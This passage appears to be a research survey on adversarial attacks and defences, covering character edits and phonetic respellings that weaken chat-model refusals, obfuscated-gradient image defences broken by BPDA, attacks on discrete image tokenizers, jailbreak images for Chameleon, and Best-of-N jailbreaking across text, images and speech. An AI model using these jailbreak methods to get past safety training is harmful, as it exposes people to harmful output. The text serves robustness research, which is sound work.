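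*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so it works with any encoder. A sentence of 60 characters has 121 places to edit, counting the characters and the gaps around them. Charmer puts a space in each place in turn and keeps the 20 places where the loss is highest. It then tries deletion and every character in the alphabet at those places, makes the most damaging edit, and starts again. With an alphabet of 70 characters, each round takes about 1,540 queries, compared with about 8,590 for trying every edit at every place.

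Charmer changed BERT's classification of every film review that BERT had originally classified correctly, with 1.47 edits on average. It also succeeded on 93.5% to 97.1% of examples in three tasks against Llama 2-Chat 7B, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. These models are old, and none of the tests involved refusals.

Charmer's success rate against BERT on news topic classification was 98.51%, close to HotFlip's 98.16% against a character-level model on the same collection of stories. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different budgets and different access to their target models, but it gives no sign that character-level input protected the older model.

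Charmer also broke a defence that works by changing the input representation. *Robust Encodings* (2020) groups words that typos could confuse with one another and gives the classifier only a code for each group. The paper tests this defence against attackers who can make one edit per word and cannot change the first or last letter. Even those rules allow 431,842,320 misspellings of "the movie was miserable". Abad Rocamora and colleagues first ran Charmer under similar rules, then lifted one rule at a time.

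| Rules for the attacker | Success against robust encodings (%) |
|---|---|
| All rules in force | 0.96 |
| May edit a word more than once | 5.46 |
| May edit last letters | 71.72 |
| May edit first letters | 88.93 |
| May use characters other than lowercase English letters | 98.09 |
| No rules | 100 |

The defence nearly eliminated one class of attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 8.5 points, and the vulnerability moved to edits that were just as easy to make. Training BERT on Charmer's edits worked better, reducing the success rate of one-character attacks from 64% to 20%, but an attack that replaced whole words still succeeded 95% of the time.

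### Misspelled requests and safety training

More recently, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether character edits can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. They propose that such edits work because a tokenizer breaks a misspelled word into fragments, and the three public safety-training datasets they surveyed contain no deliberately fragmented text. In five families of models, a search for edits that break up safety-related words changed the first token from a refusal to something else on 80% to 100% of the requests the models had refused. This measure does not show whether the full answers were harmful.

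Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, checked the models' full answers. They turned 460 harmful requests into hypothetical scenarios, mixed in Hindi written in Latin letters, and then respelled sensitive words by sound, as in "dezain" for "design". The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers and, excluding refusals, how many of their answers to the respelled requests were relevant.

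| Model | English | Mixed with Hindi | Mixed and respelled | Relevant when respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 evidently interpreted the respelled requests correctly, and respelling roughly doubled their rates of harmful answers compared with Hindi mixing alone. Respelling lowered both attack success and relevance for the other two models.

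Aswal and Jaiswal then trained linear probes on Llama 3's internal vectors to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones. The probes also worked on respelled requests in layers 7 to 17, but did no better than chance on them from layer 24 onwards. When the researchers trained the layers after 17 to treat respelled requests like their English versions, the attack's success rate fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

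They call this causal evidence and trace the failure to the tokenizer. But the experiment left the tokenizer unchanged, so it shows only that the model can learn to refuse respelled requests. It doesn't establish that fragments caused the original failure. They also didn't test phonetic spellings in otherwise ordinary English. One of their examples of a fragmented word, "bhed bhav", is a Hindi translation of "discrimination" rather than a respelling.

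*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested edits such as invisible characters and letters from other alphabets, and reports average success rates from 18.5% for gpt-oss 20B to 85.5% for Mistral 7B. The study used only ten base requests, scored answers partly by keywords, and gives no rate for unedited requests. The special characters may have contributed little to Mistral 7B's high rate, because *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) found that the model gave harmful answers to 91% of plain requests.

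### Weak refusals or lost meaning?

A model may also fail to refuse because it has not understood the request. If so, its answers should be off topic rather than harmful, and the same edits should hurt its performance on harmless tasks. Maddula sorted the answers of five small open models to 300 requests in several forms. Some of the edited versions also added emojis or extra words. The shares below are percentages.

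| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Lookalike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Digits for letters (leetspeak) | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

None of the edits raised the overall rate of harmful answers, and the heavier ones mostly made the models misunderstand the request. With lookalike letters, however, 46 of the 253 harmful answers were new failures, meaning the same model had not answered the plain request harmfully. They make up 4% of the cases where the plain request got no harmful answer, and some must be chance, because Maddula sampled only one answer per request.

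Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested comprehension directly by giving ten open models harmful requests in leetspeak and in Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters. On average, leetspeak reduced refusals from 98% to 48%, but nearly all the non-refusals were off topic. Counting every non-refusal as a jailbreak would have given a success rate above 50%. Specific, usable harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of answers for any model and form of rewriting, compared with up to 5.0% for requests in their normal script.

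The models could recover the meaning of a rewritten request when asked to, but often failed to do so when simply answering it. When Bin Safi showed them a rewritten request with four possible meanings, they chose the right one more than 76% of the time in ten of the twelve combinations of model and script where the test was valid, compared with 25% for guessing. Asking a model to convert the request to normal script and then answer its own version increased refusals in eleven of fifteen combinations. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate for Hindi requests rose from 34% to 86%.

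Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of fragmentation alone in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* by giving models maths problems with the text unchanged but every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. Large models can therefore read fragments well. Extra characters did much more harm. Adding one invisible character after every letter reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 95.6% to 57.5%, and adding three reduced it to 2.2%.

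In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), models lost more correct answers under edits that produced more tokens, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. But heavier edits add noise as well as tokens, so these correlations cannot separate the effects of the two.

One of Zhuo and colleagues' results does suggest that the tokenizer is at fault. Inserting one "A" after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, which was lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had merged many of the extra letters with their neighbours. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, inserting one letter was no longer worse than inserting two. A byte-level model should avoid the damage caused by this merging.

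Both explanations are therefore partly right. Heavy edits mostly destroy a request's meaning for small models, and in many reported jailbreaks of this kind the model probably misunderstood the request. Lighter edits can leave the meaning clear and still weaken refusals, as the phonetic respellings did in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The re-splitting attacks on identical text are stronger evidence that fragments can weaken refusals. Weak refusals are probably a bigger factor in larger models, which read fragments better.

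### The missing byte-level comparison

The claim about safety training combines two possible causes. The training data may lack misspelled requests, or the tokenizer may make misspelled words look too different from the originals. A byte-level model trained on the same data would have only the first problem, so testing such a model could distinguish the two causes.

Nobody appears to have published a worst-case search or a jailbreak test on a safety-trained byte-level model. The published robustness results for the Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net and *ByT5* (2021), an early byte-level model, come from noise tests. CANINE, a character-level model also from 2021, only encodes text, so it cannot write an answer. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) applies five fixed kinds of noise to HellaSwag, where its model averages 29.0% and an ordinary one 27.7%, both barely above chance.

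Attacking an existing byte model would not isolate the effect of input representation, because its training data may also differ from the subword model's. For example, Ai2 converted the subword model Olmo 3 7B into the byte-level model Bolmo, but included some character-level data in the conversion training. If Bolmo resisted character edits better than Olmo, that data could be the reason.

A fair experiment would start with two models of the same size, one reading subwords and the other bytes, trained from scratch on the same text. One copy of each would then get safety training with normally spelled requests only, and another copy would get safety training that also included misspelled requests. Before attacking the four models, researchers would check that the models refused normally spelled requests equally often, and measure how well each understood harmless requests with the same edits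 used in the attack.

Charmer's method would suit the attack because it needs only text and output scores. Each model should also face a gradient-guided search built for its encoder. The researchers should report success against both the number of queries and the total computing time, because a query may take longer on one model than on another. The searches have to allow many tries. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), repeated random edits succeeded on most of the tested requests within about 10,000 tries, and success did not follow a fixed power law, so results from a few hundred tries could be misleading. Judges would need to separate harmful answers from off-topic ones.

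If the byte model resisted attacks better only when safety training lacked misspellings, its advantage would be generalising refusals to new spellings, and developers could get the same benefit by adding misspelled requests to a subword model's training. If the two attack success rates converged as the search budget grew, reading bytes would only have lengthened the attacker's search. A lasting gap under both kinds of safety training would be good evidence that reading bytes protects against character edits. The researchers would then need to run suffix and role-play attacks on all four models to learn whether the vulnerability had moved.

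## Adaptive attacks on quantized and tokenized images

Designers of image classifiers have tried rounding or re-encoding the input pixels as a defence, hoping to erase an attacker's small changes. Researchers have run many adaptive attacks on these defences. Often the new encoding had only disrupted the usual search for harmful changes, and the apparent protection vanished once attackers adapted their search.

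### Thermometer encoding

A classifier normally receives each colour value as one number. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed replacing that number with a row of bits that fills up from one end, like the column in a thermometer. With l levels and a colour value x between 0 and 1, bit k is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not above 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. A pixel of 0.69 has the same code, while a pixel of 0.71 has the code 1111111000. Each bit has its own weights in the network, so the network can respond quite differently to the step at 0.7 than to the step at 0.8. Buckman and colleagues wanted this encoding to break the nearly linear response behind the √d rule.

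The encoding also stops PGD from working. The code stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow.

Harmful shifts can still exist after quantization. With ten levels, an attacker who may move each pixel value by up to 0.031 cannot change the code for 0.66. But an earlier workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* used sixteen levels, each 0.0625 wide, so the same attacker could push almost any pixel across a threshold.

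Buckman and colleagues knew PGD would not work, so they designed their own attack. It treats each pixel as a blend of all the codes within the attacker's reach, uses gradients to adjust the blend, and then picks one code. Against this attack, a network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training classified 79.16% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best earlier result was 50.00%, from adversarial training alone.

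Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a much stronger attack, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the image through the real encoding to get the network's answer. When it works backwards to compute gradients, it replaces the staircase with a ramp:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For the pixel of 0.66, the ramp gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every value up recovers the true code. (The paper prints "floor", which would round them all down to zero.) The first six values rise with the pixel, so the attacker can add up the gradients for those six bits and use the total to decide whether to make the pixel lighter or darker. Individual steps may be wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The attacker has to keep the real encoding in the forward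 pass, because using the ramp in both directions made the attack many times less effective.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may move each value by 0.031, or about eight colour steps out of 255.

| Network | Accuracy under the earlier attack (%) | Accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
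| Adversarial training alone | 50 | 47 |

The encoding gave no protection by itself, and combining it with adversarial training gave less protection than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined network had trained against the weaker attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack.

### Hidden gradients

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change the attacker may make. A change that causes an error counts against the model even if a particular attack doesn't find it, so a failed attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. Thermometer encoding left such changes in place for nearly every image but made them harder to find. The vulnerability didn't move, in the sense used here, because small pixel changes still caused errors.

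Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradients useless to an attacker. Some defences do this with a step that cannot be differentiated, such as rounding. Others change the input randomly, which attackers get round by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The same methods defeated reduced colour depth and JPEG compression, for which attackers only had to compute gradients as if the transformation left the image unchanged.

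Some symptoms can reveal the problem before anyone builds a better attack. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so something is wrong if attacks copied from another model work better. In the workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding*, the paper's own attack left accuracy at 79.16%, but examples built against an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered it to 67.96%. With 64 levels, the figures were 69.37% and 51.82%. Other warning signs are that random guessing finds harmful changes a gradient search misses, or that a much larger allowed shift hardly helps the attacker.

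In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) reduced each colour to four levels. Without adversarial training, they reported about 79% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, against 82% on clean images, but they tested only a single-step attack. Doubling the allowed shift from 8 to 16 colour steps should roughly double the number of pixels that can cross a threshold, yet accuracy stayed at about 79%. With adversarial training, accuracy was 82.7% for both shifts. These results are probably due more to a weak attack than to a robust network.

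### Why rounding works on handwritten digits

Rounding can give real protection on some images. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested the simplest version, which rounds each colour value to the nearest of k evenly spaced levels. The attacks used BPDA wherever they had to pass through the rounding step. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy without and with rounding, for networks not trained on rounded images.

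| Images | Training | Allowed shift (colour steps) | Levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ordinary | 77 | 2 | 99.2 / 98.8 | 0.0 / 75.4 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 77 | 2 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 92.7 / 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 2 | 8 | 95.0 / 83.7 | 4.2 / 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 8 | 8 | 87.3 / 86.5 | 45.5 / 46.8 |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 4 | 8 | 96.4 / 94.0 | 5.2 / 12.9 |

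Rounding MNIST images to pure black and white raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%, but it helped little on photographs. Retraining an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on two-level images raised its accuracy under attack to 46.4%, but only against shifts of two colour steps, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.4%.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if rounding turns them into the same image, and an attacker gains nothing by moving within a class. Let Cᵢ be the set of codes that pixel i can reach under the allowed shift. The number of different rounded images within the attacker's reach is then

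|C₁| × |C₂| × … × |C_d|.

Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. A pixel of 0.05 rounds to 0, and it still does after a shift of 0.3 raises it to 0.35. In the median MNIST image, an attacker could change only about 47 of the 784 pixels after rounding, which gives 2⁴⁷ reachable images, or about 10¹⁴. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a codebook of 300 colours, and the median number of reachable images was 300²⁷⁶, or about 10⁶⁸⁴. An ordinary network misclassifies some images close to almost every input, so with that many images in reach, at least one is very likely to get the wrong label.

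Using fewer codes would reduce the count but also discard information. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with one-pixel images whose correct label alternates between two classes across many narrow intervals of pixel value. With far fewer codes than intervals, images from different classes share a code and no classifier can separate them. With about as many codes as intervals, neighbouring codes are so close together that a small shift in pixel value changes both the code and the label. A defence can avoid this trade-off only if the pixel values form well-separated clusters.

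They also chose codes from the data by repeatedly taking the most common colour in the training images and removing the colours near it. With 300 of these codes, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 46.9% under attack, about the same as with evenly spaced codes. CIFAR-10 colours do not form separate clusters, so no good set of codes existed.

On MNIST the protection can be proved for individual images. The check lists every code an attacker could reach for each pixel, then runs the network on every combination. If all the answers are correct, no attack within the limit can succeed. This check certified 96.43% of the 10,000 test images for shifts of up to 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method, which was much more complicated. At 0.3 it certified only 4.31%, mostly because there were too many combinations to check. Rounding alone blocks the attack on an image only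 when every pixel has a single reachable code; otherwise the network also has to classify all the reachable variants correctly.

### From pixels to patches

Chen and colleagues note that their argument also applies to defences that discretize patches instead of single pixels. Today's discrete image tokenizers do something similar, although their purpose is to give images and text a common format and not to resist attacks. If the encoder produces vectors h₁, h₂, … and the codebook has entries e₁, …, e_K, the token for the i-th vector is the number of the nearest entry:

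qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖.

Engineers call this step vector quantization. It divides the space of vectors into cells, one around each codebook entry, and every vector in a cell gets the same token.

Suppose a codebook has two entries, (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the border between their cells is at 0.5 on the first axis. A vector at (0.48, 0.1) is 0.49 from the first entry and 0.53 from the second, so it gets the first token. If an attacker shifts it to (0.52, 0.1), the second entry is closer and it gets the second token. The vector moved by 0.04, but the entry passed to the rest of the model moved by 1. The same shift applied to a vector at (0.1, 0.1) would have no effect. A codebook therefore erases some small changes and magnifies others, and an attacker can look for changes that it magnifies.

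Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked several tokenizers in two ways. Their cheaper attack looks for a pixel shift δ that pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from where they started:

maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖².

The attack that takes less computation requires the tokenizer's weights but not its codebook, the correct label or the model that reads the tokens. AutoAttack, which takes more computation, is a standard set of strong attacks that targets the whole classifier. To get gradients past the codebook, Bhagwatkar and colleagues treated the step that picks the nearest entry as if it passed vectors through unchanged, which is the simplest form of BPDA.

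UniTok, one of the tokenizers, correctly classified 99.2% of images from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. When AutoAttack could shift each colour value by up to two steps out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.0%. A finite codebook therefore does not prevent changes too small to see from causing misclassification. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not attack a continuous encoder trained on the same data, so the result does not show whether the codebook helped slightly or made things worse.

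The weakness also affects language models that take the tokens as input. In a system that combines UniTok with a language model based on Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at the same shift. An attacker with access to only the tokenizer could also make the system describe a different picture by shifting an image until its vectors resembled the other picture's.

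### How far the vectors move

Changing an image's tokens does not necessarily change the model's answer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked TiTok, which uses 128 tokens per image, with shifts of four steps. Even the attacks that failed to change the answer altered about 125 of the 128 tokens.

In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues separated the two effects on X-rays and on photographs of retinas and skin. One attack was designed only to push each vector across the nearest cell border. Another started the same way but kept pushing. Neither used the diagnosis, but a third attack did, along with the gradients of a classifier applied to the image after a decoder reconstructs it from the tokens.

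The table gives results for MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 means a perfect ranking of sick and healthy patients, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means the attacker has completely reversed the ranking.

| Attack | Tokens changed (%) | Diagnosis from redrawn image | Diagnosis from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.954 | 0.919 |
| Crosses the border and stops | 99.3 | 0.951 | 0.868 |
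| Keeps pushing | 98.6 | 0.923 | 0.239 |
| Uses the diagnosis | 81.3 | 0.000 | 0.744 |

The first two attacks both changed nearly all the tokens, but only the one that moved the vectors about twice as far seriously damaged diagnosis from tokens. A plausible reason is that neighbouring codebook entries have similar meanings, so switching to a neighbouring entry changes little. If so, the codebook behaves much like a continuous encoder with some rounding and has much the same weakness.

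The damage varied between tokenizers. The attack that kept pushing lowered the score for diagnosis from tokens by 0.680 on MedITok, 0.186 on UniTok, which has the same architecture, and 0.028 on a tokenizer with a single codebook. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images through MedITok, answered 1% of questions correctly after the attack that kept pushing and 98% after the one that stopped. In one case it reported advanced disease in a healthy retina. The LLaVA-Med test used only 20 images from each collection and a larger shift.

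A common idea for a defence is to redraw an image by encoding and decoding it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. The last row of the table shows that the attack that used the diagnosis drove the score for redrawn images to almost zero on all four tokenizers. The classifier was just as easy to fool without a tokenizer, and redrawing the image did not remove the changes that fooled it.

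### Training the tokenizer's encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used their less compute-intensive attack for adversarial training. They fine-tuned the encoder to keep its vectors for an attacked image close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean image. They kept the codebook and every later component fixed, and the training images needed no labels. The table shows UniTok's accuracy, in percent, under AutoAttack. ImageNet is the harder test because it has a thousand classes.

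| Shift used in training | Imagenette, clean | Shift of 2/255 | Shift of 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | Shift of 2/255 | Shift of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| 8/255 | 97.8 | 91.5 | 82.7 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| 12/255 | 95.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 42.3 | 32.1 | 23.6 |

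On Imagenette, training with the smallest shift restored most of the accuracy and barely lowered accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, where training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 raised accuracy under the stronger attack by 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 9. Training at 16/255 was worse than training at 12/255 on almost every measure. This trade-off would occur if the encoder had to give up fragile but useful patterns.

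The repaired encoder also made the language model that reads UniTok's tokens more robust. With training at 8/255, the model's average accuracy on questions about images under the smaller shift rose from 10.0% to 47.1%, while its clean accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.1%. In a separate test, adversarially training an entire Imagenette classifier gave better results on Imagenette. But when the researchers put that classifier's tokenizer back into a general image-and-text model, clean accuracy on two retrieval tasks was 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with about 60% for a tokenizer with encoder-only training.

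These gains look real, because AutoAttack could bypass the codebook and was not the attack used in training. Measured accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of attack. On ImageNet, the UniTok encoder trained at 8/255 scored 61.5% under the lower-compute attack with a shift of 4/255, which would suggest complete protection, but it scored 23.6% under AutoAttack. Protection also weakens as the shifts grow. On Imagenette, an encoder trained at 4/255 kept 58.7% accuracy when the lower-compute attack used shifts of 8/255, but only 8.5% at 16/255.

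Loughzali and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. Against a fixed set of attacks, their fine-tuned encoders and decoders seemed to protect diagnoses made from redrawn images, with scores of 0.858 to 0.996. Against BPDA, the scores fell to about zero on three of the four tokenizers, and they concluded that the training had only obfuscated the gradients. This does not contradict the UniTok results, because the two studies used different setups. Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 images, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used ImageNet, which has over a million. The Loughzali system also passed the redrawn image to a classifier that had no protection of its own.

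Another of their defences adds noise before the codebook lookup and takes a majority vote, which provides a mathematical guarantee of stability. For one tokenizer, it certified at least 98% of the images in two collections as stable, but the diagnoses were no better than guessing. A model that always gives the same answer is also stable, so the certificate means little unless accuracy is reported too.

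### Jailbreak images for a model with image tokens

The attacks described so far cause errors. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) examines whether an image could jailbreak Chameleon, a family of Meta models that turns each image into 1,024 tokens and reads them alongside text tokens. Chameleon's codebook blocks gradients, so an attacker cannot directly use them to adjust the pixels and make a harmful answer more likely.

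To get past the codebook, the attacker trains a small network, called a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate it smoothly. The network outputs either the vectors that the language model would receive for the image or a probability for each possible token. Both versions let the attacker compute gradients from the model's answer back to the pixels. The attacker then adjusts an image, with no limit on how strange it may look, until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request.

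The next table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for 80 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter model. Each request has its own image or text suffix. The last column gives results after a further defence called Circuit Breakers, with the shortcut in place for the images.

| Attack | Shortcut in place of the codebook | Real codebook | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 | 1.3 |
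| Image, shortcut to token probabilities | 71.3 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Image, shortcut to vectors | 70.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Text suffix (GCG) | – | 63.8 | 10.0 |

The highest success rate, 72.5%, came from a single image that the researchers had optimised on ten other requests and then used for all 80. Rando and colleagues estimate that a successful image needed a little over a third as much computing as a successful GCG suffix, although it had about fifty times as many tokens to adjust. GCG has to try hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step, while the image attack follows one gradient.

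The headline figures overstate what someone could do by uploading an image. They were measured with the shortcut in place of the real codebook, a change that only someone running the model can make. With the real codebook, the better image attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests, fewer than the text suffixes. The shortcut to vectors, which had produced the image with the 72.5% success rate, failed on every request in the test with separate images. The codebook thus gave some protection against these images.

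That protection may not last. Athalye and colleagues found that an approximation works far better when it replaces the blocked step only in the backward pass. The Chameleon attack appears to have used its approximation in both passes while searching, so it optimized its images against a slightly different model from the real one. An attack that kept the real codebook in the forward pass would probably do better than 47.5%. The images also evade filters that reject prompts that are unusually hard for a language model to predict, because they made prompts slightly more predictable, whereas GCG suffixes made them less predictable.

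Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues trained the defence only on text, then optimised new images against the defended model. It still reduced the success of image attacks from about 70% to between 0% and 3.8%. Single images meant for many requests succeeded at most 10.0% of the time. The defence acts on vectors inside the network, after text and images have entered the same stream of tokens, which may be why it did not need examples of attacked images.

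The attacker had usable gradients and still mostly failed, which is better evidence that the weakness was repaired than a failure caused by blocked gradients would be. But the defended model often produced gibberish, and Rando and colleagues did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as successful jailbreaks. They also kept the same attack objective instead of designing one to counter the disruption, so a fully adaptive attack might succeed more often.

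## The same request given as text, image or speech

An attacker can write a request in an image or read it aloud to a model that accepts pictures and sound, without optimising any pixels. Researchers test how much the channel matters by changing only how the same content reaches the model. Most of these comparisons measure how often models refuse harmful requests. One measures a different failure, how often planted information misleads a model into a wrong answer.

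### One attack on three channels

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran the same attack on text, images and speech. The attack randomly changes a harmful request and resubmits it until the model complies or the tries run out. In text it scrambles and capitalises letters, in images it varies the font, colour and position of the written request, and in speech it varies speed, pitch and background noise. Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests and manually checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged.

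After 7,200 tries per request, the attack had succeeded on 87% of requests given to GPT-4o as text and 56% of those given as images. It succeeded on 71% of requests given as speech to the separate Realtime version of GPT-4o. On every model that accepted both text and images, the attack succeeded less often with images. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it succeeded more often with speech than with text, by ten percentage points. All these models are old. Scrambling letters may also be a stronger or weaker change than altering a voice, so the differences may come partly from the attacks rather than the type of input.

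The results also depend on the number of tries N. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates roughly followed

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and channel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates for text, 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. Asked once, with the request unaltered, the same model complied 0.6% of the time. A comparison between channels therefore means little unless the attacker gets the same number of tries in each.

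### Typed, written in an image or shown as a scene

More recent studies test each request once. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 472 harmful requests to ten open vision-language models (VLMs), which read both images and text. They typed the request, wrote it in an image, or showed a picture of the harmful activity. Both kinds of image came with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

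| Model | Typed | Written in an image | Shown as a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
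| GLM-4.1V 9B, thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

Writing the request in an image lowered refusals by more than five points on only three of the ten models. Showing it as a scene lowered refusals on all ten, but a scene rarely conveys the whole request. A model that describes an innocent version of the activity lowers the refusal rate without giving a harmful answer.

Attacks can also work less well as images than as text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts to four models, both as text and as black letters on a white square, again with GPT-4o as the judge. They varied the letter size from 6 to 28 pixels, then distorted the images that had 20-pixel letters. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

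| Model | Typed | Image, best letter size | 6-pixel letters | Turned 30° | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 15.0 | 37.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.9 | 48.2 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 |

Attack success rose steeply as the letters grew from 6 to about 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that legibility no longer limited the attack at larger sizes. Small differences in these figures mean little, because Balakrishnan and colleagues tested undistorted 20-pixel text twice and Qwen3-VL's rate was 48.2% the first time and 43.4% the second.

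The prompts favour text because their designers wrote them for it. Almost a quarter had suffixes from GCG, the gradient-guided search, and on GPT-4o these succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed but only 4.9% as images. There is no reason to expect a suffix tuned to particular tokens to work as an image. But the GCG prompts explain only part of the gap, since without them GPT-4o's success rates would still be about 23% for text and 8% for images, and Claude's about 43% and 20%.

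Attacks succeed less often through images, but this doesn't protect a model that also accepts text, since the attacker can choose between them. On GPT-4o, an attacker who could send each prompt as both text and an image would have succeeded on between 35.6% and 43.3% of prompts, depending on how many succeeded in both forms. The lower image rates would help only if the operator turned all typed text into images before the model read it. Some recent systems do this to fit long documents into fewer tokens.

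### An image with nothing on it

Comparisons between text and images can mislead because merely attaching an image can change how often a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent typed requests to 17 open models with and without a plain white picture. They tested 22 settings, counting a model twice if its reasoning mode could be switched on and off. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, and an open model judged the answers.

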